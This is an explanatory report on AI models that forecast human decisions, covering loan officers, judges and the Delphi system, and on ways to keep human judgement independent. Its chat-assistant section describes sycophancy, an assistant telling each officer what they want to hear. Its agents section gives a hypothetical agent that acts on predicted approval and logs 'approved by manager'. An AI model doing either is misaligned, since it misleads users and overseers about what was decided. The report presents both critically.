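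Their other objections are harder to fix with a label. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check that guess by weighing the ox, but an average of moral opinions mostly reflects the majority view, and in parts of Europe the majority holds hostile views of Roma people. Moral standards also change through argument. The workers could have defended or withdrawn their judgements if asked, but they had no control over how the program combined those judgements, and no one person held the resulting view. A visitor who disagreed with Delphi had nobody to argue with, much like the critic of a model trained on a court's sentences.

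Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, describes how the Delphi website changed. Within days the researchers added a disclaimer, and later they added terms that visitors had to accept by ticking three boxes. They also replaced "says" with "speculates", called Delphi a prototype for modelling people's moral judgements, and warned against using its output as advice. "Speculates" was an odd choice, because it marked the answer as uncertain but still presented it as Delphi's own verdict, when visitors needed to know whose views Delphi was predicting. Allen and Karlan doubted that the disclaimers would do enough, because ordinary visitors who weren't trying to make the program fail might not find its flaws and might credit it with moral authority.

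The team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is much clearer. It describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, who were mainly educated and white. The team publishes the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, and says Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give people ethical advice. They report that Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8 percent of held-back examples, which by this description measures agreement with those workers.

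One test of Delphi shows how easily forecasts and recommendations get mixed up. Researchers gave it about 8,000 statements on human rights, such as that poor people have the right to own property, and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people should have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2 percent. Some of the original disagreements may have been predictions about the world as it is, where many people lack rights they ought to have, but a reader can't tell from the output whether Delphi is predicting what happens or judging what should.

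Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct Delphi, in one new version by combining its predictions with ten moral principles. This version scored 3.7 points higher on a set of morally charged trick questions and 2 points lower on matching the original judgements. The change may well be worthwhile, but the output is no longer a plain forecast of what the workers would say, and a label should mention that the developers have overridden some of the predictions. Likewise, if a bank removed the 10-point deduction for irregular income from its model, the model would become a better guide to lending but predict its officers' decisions less accurately.

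### What an honest label contains

For the mortgage applicant in the first example, a full label might read:

> This is a forecast of a decision. About 35 of 100 loan officers at this bank would approve this file if they decided alone. The forecast is based on 6,200 decisions that 48 officers made between January 2023 and June 2024, before officers could see forecasts. It leaves out phone calls, interviews and anything else missing from the file. It is not an estimate of repayment or a judgement about whether the bank should lend.

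The label names the officers because "you would probably refuse this" may come from a model of the whole office, not just the officer reading it. An officer who knows that can ask whether colleagues share the same reasons. The dates matter because decisions become outdated, as the Stanford hospital's orders did within a few years, and because an officer may know of a policy change since June 2024.

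The words "before officers could see forecasts" prevent a less obvious mistake. In an earlier example, deference raised the recorded approval rate for a file from 70 to 94 percent. A label reading "94 percent of officers approved files like this" would match the records but overstate how often officers would approve such files on their own. If the bank doesn't know which decisions were unassisted, the label should state that.

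The number also needs an explanation. "35 percent" could mean that about a third of the officers would always approve this file and the rest never would. It could also mean that every officer would approve it about a third of the time. In the first case, the officers disagree about the file and should probably discuss why. In the second, their judgement of this file is mostly noise, and averaging several readings would help more. Fitting a model to one decision per file usually won't show which case applies, so the bank would need some files that several officers had read and some that the same officer had read twice.

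The list of missing information lets officers see when they have information that the model lacks. An officer who has just phoned the applicant's employer can see that the forecast doesn't include the call. The last sentence is there because, without it, people guess, like the resident who assumed that the AI had learned the best standard.

Officers who handle 40 files a day won't read more than 60 words on each. The number's source and omissions are the same for most files, so officers could learn them once and look them up when needed. The screen should still show whose decisions the number predicts and that it isn't a judgement about the loan.

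### One file in three wordings

Suppose a second model estimates that the same applicant has an 86 percent chance of repaying, and the bank's cut-off is 80 percent. The screen could show the forecast, the recommendation, or both in separate boxes:

- "About 35 of 100 officers here would approve this file. This is not an estimate of repayment."
- "Approve. The estimated chance of repayment is 86 percent, and the bank's cut-off is 80 percent."
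- "What officers here would do: about 35 of 100 would approve. What the bank's lending rule implies: approve, with an 86 percent chance of repayment and a cut-off of 80 percent."

An officer in a hurry may mistake the 35 in the forecast for a very poor credit score. Replacing the number with "most officers here would refuse this" avoids that mistake but puts more pressure on the officer to conform. Even an officer who understands the statement may assume that the majority has a good reason to refuse. Sometimes it does, but here the low figure might come entirely from the officers' habit of marking down irregular income.

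Nobody is likely to mistake "approve" for a prediction about the officers, but an officer may assume that the recommendation takes account of the law and the applicant's interests, when the cut-off is based only on the bank's profit. The 86 percent is also less reliable than it seems, because officers refuse most files like this one, so the repayment model has data on few comparable borrowers. An officer who sees only the recommendation could not know this.

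Only the combined version shows the officer a disagreement worth looking into. Either the office is marking down a group of good borrowers, or its officers are learning something from their phone calls that the repayment model can't use. But the combined version also creates problems. An officer might average 35 and 86, get about 60, and refuse the loan because 60 is below the cut-off, although that average means nothing. Another might cite whichever line supports a decision already made. Officers might also mistake agreement between the two lines for two independent opinions, when both models learned from files that the same officers had handled.

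A bank could check for misreadings by asking officers what would prove each line wrong. The forecast is wrong if officers deciding alone would approve many more or many fewer than 35 of 100 such files. An officer who answers "if she defaults" has misread the forecast. The bank should also compare officers' decisions under each wording, because people can answer correctly and still follow the number.

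### Whether people treat every number as advice

Labels would be pointless if people treated any number on a screen as advice, and some evidence suggests they do. Green and Chen's participants followed risk scores, and people in the dictator game gave away less money after reading a forecast, though neither the scores nor the forecast included a recommendation.

The emergency-call experiment counts against the strong version of this claim, because people followed a biased model when it gave instructions but not when it raised flags. The experiment doesn't show how much a label would reduce people's deference to forecasts of their own decisions. The reduction could be small, but a label is also useful to people other than the officer. An applicant who challenges a refusal could learn that the officer had seen a prediction of refusal, not a finding about her finances. Developers of the next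 model would know which decisions were made after a forecast.

Labeling an output a forecast can't do much where the institution punishes disagreement with it. If managers demand a written explanation from anyone who approves a file that the AI predicts most officers would refuse, they are using the forecast as an instruction, and the label is misleading. A bank that wants officers to believe the label has to let them depart from the forecast as freely as they would from a colleague's guess.

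### Chat assistants that predict approval

A chat assistant can produce a forecast of a decision even if nobody designed it to. Developers train these assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is a decision label. It records that somebody preferred an answer, which is some evidence that the answer was good. But people also like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns to predict ratings can learn to tell them so, which researchers call sycophancy.

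Suppose a loan officer tells an assistant that an applicant's income looks unstable and refusal seems best, then asks whether it agrees, and it says yes. A colleague with the same file tells the assistant she leans towards approval, and it agrees with her too. Each answer is an accurate forecast of what that officer will agree with, but each officer takes it for an independent opinion.

In the formula R(f) = u + w(f − u), the forecast f now equals the officer's own view u, so the decision stays the same whatever w is. A study of deference would find no influence. But the forecast can still do harm by reducing the officer's doubts, because an officer who was unsure and would have phoned the employer may now feel confident enough to skip the call.

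Often an assistant only needs to predict what the user wants, as when someone asks for a letter in their own style. Predicting what the user wants becomes a problem when they ask what is true or what would be best. In the loan example, the assistant could separate its forecast from its recommendation by noting that the officer seems inclined to refuse, then giving the case for approval if the file supports one.

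Developers have rules against sycophancy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, told assistants not to flatter users or always agree with them, and said the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also tells it to avoid sycophancy and to give honest assessments that people may not want to hear. These documents describe intended behavior and aren't evidence of how the models actually behave. Anyone can test the rule about phrasing by asking a model the same question twice with opposite opinions attached, as the two loan officers did by accident.

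### Agents that act on predicted approval

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as sending letters or changing records, and it often has to guess what its user would allow. Suppose a bank's agent handles 200 requests to waive a late fee and estimates a 95 percent chance that the manager would agree to each one. If the estimates are accurate, the manager would have refused about ten of them. If the agent grants them all and writes "approved by manager" in the log, nobody can find those ten, because the log records a forecast as a decision. A model later trained on the log would learn to predict that this manager approves every waiver.

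An accurate entry would read "manager not asked; predicted approval 95 percent". The agent doesn't have to ask every time. If asking takes up $2 of the manager's time and the chance of refusal is 5 percent, acting without asking is cheaper on average when an unwanted action would cost less than $40. The manager could authorise the agent to waive small fees on that basis, and the log could then cite this general permission. The calculation doesn't apply when a particular person must make the decision. If the law or the bank's rules require an officer to approve a mortgage, even a 99 percent forecast of approval doesn't meet the requirement.

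Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. A predicted refusal can therefore be enough to stop an agent, but a report like this does not count as approval, and a prediction that someone would approve is even weaker evidence. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidelines, agents should stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, so there too the user decides what is permitted.

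### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it lists as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness and those that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify by detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading.

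A model of the decision-maker could do this job. A bank could run it on files that officers had already decided and send the unusual ones to a second reader. If the bank showed officers the forecasts before they decided, it would be using the forecasts to influence the decision, and this exemption would be hard to claim. Jiangsu's sentencing alerts would be a harder case if a European court adopted them. The judge has already drafted a sentence when the alert appears, but has to defend the draft to the court's leadership before issuing it. That looks like an attempt to influence the assessment, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

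Lenders have a further problem because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. A model that uses an applicant's income and debts to forecast a loan decision seems to do this, and if it compares each officer with the office average, it may be profiling the officers too. Even the overnight check might therefore count as high-risk. Calling the output a forecast wouldn't change this, just as SCHUFA's description of its score as mere information for banks didn't settle who had made the decision.

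Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. The article doesn't require providers to state whether an output is a forecast or a recommendation. But an officer who reads "35 of 100" as a chance of repayment has misinterpreted it, and a provider that never explained the number would struggle to argue that it had made a correct interpretation possible.

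The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to the listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since a warning only partly protected the participants in Vicente and Matute's follow-up experiment.

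## Keeping and testing independent judgement

Laws such as the AI Act rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without specifying what the human does. An institution can check what the human does and organise the work so that a person still decides, but each procedure takes time, requires data or means giving up some good advice.

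### What people add to a program

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly half the usual spread in scores. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Their 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found much the same: people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

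Partial deference is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a program is right on 80 percent of files and an officer on 70 percent. If the officer switches to the program's answer in a random half of their disagreements, the officer's accuracy rises to 75 percent. To beat the program, the officer has to recognize when the program is wrong. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the 2024 review found losses where the AI was better than people and gains where it wasn't.

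These are averages over very different experiments, and they depend on each task having a better and a worse answer, so they are more relevant to predicting repayment than to choosing a sentence. They also don't show that a bank should remove its officers, who may know things that aren't in the file.

Asking staff whether they defer to a forecast isn't a reliable way to find out. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that even judges who said they concentrated on the details of a case often deferred to the risk score. It also cites experiments in which people underestimated how much advice had influenced them.

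### Deciding before seeing the forecast

The simplest safeguard is to make the officer enter a decision before the forecast appears. The software locks that entry and records any later change separately, so the bank keeps both the unassisted decision and the final one.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Most groups gave an estimate first, then saw a risk score in all or some cases. The marks for their estimates use the same scale as in Green and Chen's experiment, where higher is better.

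| When people saw the score | Average mark | Deference weight |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When a program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The score alone reached about 0.80. Deciding first and then always seeing the score was clearly better than having no score. The weight of 0.32 is about half the 0.61 that Green and Chen measured, although they calculated theirs from the averages of separate groups.

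However, the first estimates didn't stay independent. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People who never saw its scores answered zero 10.5 percent of the time, and those answers were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the score after making their own estimate almost stopped answering zero. They had learned to imitate the algorithm before seeing its score, so locking in a first estimate keeps the current forecast from influencing it but doesn't remove the influence of earlier ones.

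Deciding first also takes time. GRADE saved time by letting reviewers skip full readings, and a department that required an independent score for every applicant would lose most of that saving. Staff who know a forecast is coming may enter careless first answers. The bank could check for this by comparing first answers with decisions on files where no forecast appears.

### Showing the forecast less often

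The software could show the forecast only after the officer has entered a decision, and only if the two differ. If officers match the model on 80 percent of 5,000 files, they would see 1,000 forecasts instead of 5,000, and each one they saw would give them a reason to reread the file.

But an officer who changes a decision after such a message always moves towards the model. Officers will also learn that no message means the model agrees with them, and may feel surer of mistakes they share with it. A bank could ask for a second reading of some randomly chosen files where officer and model agree, without saying whether the model agreed, though that would use up some of the time saved.

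Noti and Chen trained the program in the fourth row of the table on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when the score was likely to be closer to the truth than the person was. It showed the score in 37 percent of cases, and its choice to show or withhold it was right 74 percent of the time. People who used the program did better than people who always saw the score. People who had the score withheld at random did worse than those who always saw it, so the gain came from choosing the right cases.

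The group that saw the score at random still gave it a weight of 0.77. Within that group, people who saw the score less often followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect, so advice that is rarely shown needs to be good. With the program, people wrongly rated 23 percent of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 percent when they always saw the score. But they missed 51 percent of those who went on to break their release terms, compared with 42 percent. A court might not want to miss more violations in return for wrongly rating fewer defendants as high-risk.

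The method needs outcome labels because the program has to learn when the advice is better than the person's own judgement. A bank that has only a model of its officers' decisions can tell when the model and an officer disagree, but not which is right. The earlier proposal to withhold recommendations near the cut-off has a similar limit, because it also assumes that the designer knows what a good decision is.

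### Prompts that force reflection

Software can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for a reason or for the evidence against it. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) proposes such checkpoints for judges, drawing on experience as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. The system might ask a judge to frame the issue, then show that wording beside each party's so the judge can check whether it copies one side. It might also store the judge's first inclination and bring it back at the end. Dominguez Braswell warns that a bad checkpoint could harden the first instinct it was supposed to test, and argues that courts should protect these records as they protect a judge's notes. The proposal is reasonable but has not been tested.

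AI Engineer (2026) describes a test of stricter guidelines for proctors reviewing AI alerts about possible cheating. The researchers had mixed in fabricated alerts. The guidelines told the proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The estimated share of fabricated alerts they rejected rose from 50 to 71 percent, while the share of genuine alerts they rejected rose from 9 to 13 percent.

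Whether that is an improvement depends on how many alerts are false. If 10 of every 100 are false, the new rule catches about two more false alerts but misses almost four more genuine ones. The gains and losses are equal when 16 percent are false. A wrongful accusation may matter much more than a missed cheat, which would favour the rule even below that level. The study compared proctors before and after the change instead of assigning the guidelines at random, so something else could explain part of the difference.

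Some people respond better to such demands than others. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that people accepted wrong AI suggestions even when they could have got the answer right on their own, and that people differ in how much they enjoy thinking a problem through. According to Harvard's engineering school, her team then built a system that decides for each person and case whether to show a recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise plans for invented patients, and the version tuned for accuracy beat a system that always gave a recommendation with an explanation. Like the program Noti and Chen trained, the system depends on a task with known right answers.

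Feedback may matter as much as the prompt. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier review. When people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse. The studies also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests telling loan officers which of their loans went bad. Feedback on how often they had matched the forecast would only teach them to match it.

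### Hiding the forecast at random

None of these procedures guarantees that people are still deciding, so the institution has to measure whether they are. Suppose a bank handles 5,000 applications a year, and its software computes a forecast for every one but hides it from the officers in a random 10 percent. The software has to select those files, because a manager might choose easy ones. The officers also have to know that a missing forecast has nothing to do with the application itself.

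At the end of the year, officers have matched the forecast on 400 of the 500 hidden files, or 80 percent, and on 4,320 of the other 4,500, or 96 percent. Showing the forecast has therefore added 16 points of agreement. The margin of error on the hidden group is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.035

or about 3.5 points either way. The larger group adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, so the true effect probably lies between 12 and 20 points.

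Officers deciding without the forecast would have disagreed with it on 20 of every 100 files. When they saw it, they switched to its answer on 16 of those 20, so the deference weight is 0.80 (about 0.76 to 0.83 given the margin of error). The better estimate of the model's accuracy is therefore 80 percent, rather than the 96 percent agreement rate when officers saw the forecast.

The test is too imprecise to judge individual officers. If 20 officers share the work, each has only 25 hidden files and a margin of error of about 16 points. Hiding the forecasts also does some harm if they are useful. If they improve 3 decisions in every 100, hiding 500 of them a year leads to about 15 worse decisions. Dane County's courts accepted a similar harm when they withheld risk scores for their experiment.

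As in Dane County, the test will understate the effect if earlier forecasts have changed how officers judge the hidden files. How people respond to a forecast may also depend on what else they see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes a model in which judges follow predictions less after seeing many errors, or after seeing many "high risk" labels when they can detain only a limited number of people. A weight of 0.80 therefore applies only to the model, office and year in which it was measured.

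### What agreement cannot show

Two banks could both get these results, with identical agreement rates, even if the forecast improved decisions at one and worsened them at the other. In each, the forecast changed about 720 decisions on the 4,500 files where officers saw it. At the first bank, 540 of the changes corrected a mistake and 180 introduced one. At the second, the numbers are reversed. The first has useful advice, while the second may well have a problem with automation bias.

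Outcomes can separate the two, but this can take years. Suppose officers approve 375 of the 500 hidden files in a year and 10 percent of those borrowers default. The margin of error is 3 percentage points, so a fall in defaults from 10 to 8 percent would be too small to detect in one year. Five years of hidden files would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. The approval rates also have to be similar, because a bank can lower its default rate by refusing more people.

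Experts can give an answer sooner. The bank could ask senior underwriters to reread the 100 hidden files on which the officer and the forecast disagreed, without telling them which answer was the forecast's. If they side with the forecast on 60 and the officer on 40, officers who switched to the forecast on a random 80 of those files would, on average, have made 48 decisions better and 32 worse, a net gain of 16 in 500. But experts trained in the same office may also mark down irregular income. Courts have to rely on such reviews even more, since no later event shows that a sentence was right.

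The calculation assumes that officers switch as readily towards a bad forecast as towards a good one. To test this, the bank puts deliberately wrong forecasts on the screen, as the researchers did with the proctors' alerts, and compares how often officers follow them with how often they follow sound ones. An officer who follows 80 percent of both isn't checking the forecasts. The bank must either stop each planted error before it reaches an applicant or use closed files. It should also plant few errors, because if seeing errors makes people trust the system less, a large number would change the behaviour that the bank wants to measure.

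### Showing judges forecasts of their own rulings

Daniel Chen, an economist in Toulouse, makes the best case for showing judges the forecast openly, despite the risk that it will contaminate their judgement. Judges are inconsistent in ways that are hard to defend. For example, UNC Law's *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary* cites a paper by Chen which found that judges are 2 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they granted it in the previous case. Chen suggests that telling judges what a model of their decisions predicts could "help reduce judge-level variation and arbitrariness".

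In *Incremental AI* (2023), Chen proposes introducing AI to judges in stages. The AI first does routine work such as filling in forms. It then becomes a "choice monitor" that reminds judges of their own choices in similar cases and points out inconsistencies. Later it reports outcomes, and finally it adds colleagues' decisions. Chen expects judges to accept this more readily than a recommendation because it appeals to their wish to improve and to understand themselves.

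*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistency in more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached similar outcomes in similar cases 76 percent of the time, compared with only about 55 percent for two different magistrates. A defendant has good reason to want a magistrate to notice when a ruling departs from that magistrate's usual practice.

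An unexpected ruling isn't necessarily a lapse, though. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that none of the best simple models of a magistrate could explain, which made up 2 to 33 percent of each magistrate's cases. They read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these. Every ruling in the sample involved an error in the data, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. An alert would have helped correct the database, but it would also have put pressure on many of these magistrates to ignore something relevant. A stated reason may not be the real one, so the sample doesn't prove that the rulings were sound. Still, it counts against the suggestion in Chen's *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* that unpredictable rulings may be a sign that a judge has no strong view of the case and is more influenced by bias.

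Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that judges should not use bare predictions in individual cases. Suppose a model gets all of 800 clear cases right and half of 200 hard ones, making it 90 percent accurate overall. A judge who relies on that figure in a hard case is badly misled, because the prediction has only a 50 percent chance of being right. The judge has to study the case to find out whether it is hard, and by then the prediction adds little. Bex and Prakken also note that an accurate prediction doesn't show that the judge would be treating like cases alike, since the model may group cases that a lawyer would separate.

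Their argument is convincing against treating the forecast as the normal answer, so that a judge needs an excuse to depart from it. It is weaker against a reminder that lists earlier rulings for the judge to compare after reaching a provisional decision. Such a reminder also fits their view that only legal reasons should count.

Even so, reminders about single cases are a poor way to correct small biases. If a model matches an asylum judge on 80 percent of 1,000 rulings that follow a grant, it will flag the other 200. The 2-point effect accounts for about 20 extra refusals, and nothing shows which ones they are. A yearly report showing that the judge refuses more often after a grant would describe the problem better and put no pressure on any one ruling.

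Nobody seems to have tested whether judges shown forecasts of their own rulings become more consistent or just defer to the forecasts. A World Bank research group, DIME, describes a tool under development that would compare a judge's past decisions with new cases. In the trial it reports, court managers in Chile received feedback on measures such as how many cases their courts cleared. Productivity improved, but productivity doesn't measure the quality of rulings.

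### Training on decisions made without the model

Developers can also use the cases where the forecast was hidden to retrain the model. In the burglary example, the forecast is 20 months, judges favour 30 and the deference weight is 0.8, so judges who see the forecast impose 22 months. If the court hides the forecast in a tenth of cases, the average of all recorded sentences is 22.8 months. Retraining once on all the cases would move the forecast to 22.8 months, while retraining once on only the hidden cases would move it to 30. Developers don't need to estimate the deference weight to do this, but each record must reliably show whether the judge saw a forecast.

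Training only on cases where the forecast was hidden leaves a tenth of the data, which makes random errors about three times as large. If sentences for similar burglaries typically vary by 10 months, the average of 500 such cases is accurate to within about a month. For an offence with only 10 such cases, the margin is 6 months. The court could hide the forecast more often for rare offences, or train on the locked first entries, which cover every case but may be more influenced by the model. If the judges' own view has drifted to 28 months, both methods will recover 28. Only judges who have never worked with the forecasts, or records from before the forecasts were introduced, could reveal the drift.

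An expiry date for training data addresses a different problem, which is that old records may no longer predict new decisions. After a fixed period, developers would have to drop old records or show that they still predict recent unassisted decisions. Bex and Prakken give three conditions for past accuracy to carry over to new cases: judges must keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases must stay the same, and the model must have been right for the right reasons. The first two may not hold for old records. At the Stanford hospital, an expiry date would have removed pneumonia orders from the swine flu year while keeping most chemotherapy orders.

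Deleting records after a fixed period can do harm if nothing else preserves examples of unassisted judgement. Suppose a bank began showing forecasts to its officers in July 2024 and deletes records after two years. By July 2026 it has deleted every decision made before the forecasts were introduced and kept two years of decisions that the model influenced. If it has withheld a tenth of the forecasts from officers since the start, it still has about 1,000 unassisted decisions, well above the 100 cases that Armstrong recommended for a simple formula.

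The same hidden files can show when a model is out of date. A fall in the match rate on them from 80 to 70 percent in a year is unlikely to be due to chance. The bank still has to find out whether the applicants, its knowledge or its values have changed.

### Reviewing the standard

An institution can't determine what its standard should be from data alone, however clean the data is. Two of the Texas magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A model trained on both magistrates' decisions would predict something in between, and a consistency alert would push each magistrate towards that prediction. But someone with the authority to do so should decide whether youth counts for or against release. In Harris County, the magistrates report to elected judges, who could consider the question directly.

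Such a review might happen once a year. The people responsible would read a sample of files without forecasts, including the types staff disagree on most, and write down the standard they want and their reasons. If five people each read 60 files at 20 minutes per file, the reading alone would take 100 hours. The evidence that this works is indirect, since even the US drug guideline of 2014 may only have followed what judges were already doing.

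Reviewers who have read forecasts for years may find the model's standard natural, so the panel should include people who haven't, and it should read the reasons earlier panels gave. Developers must also update the training data to reflect the panel's decision. If the elected judges decided that youth should count in favour of release, even last month's refusals to release 20-year-olds would be out of date, and developers would have to remove or relabel them.
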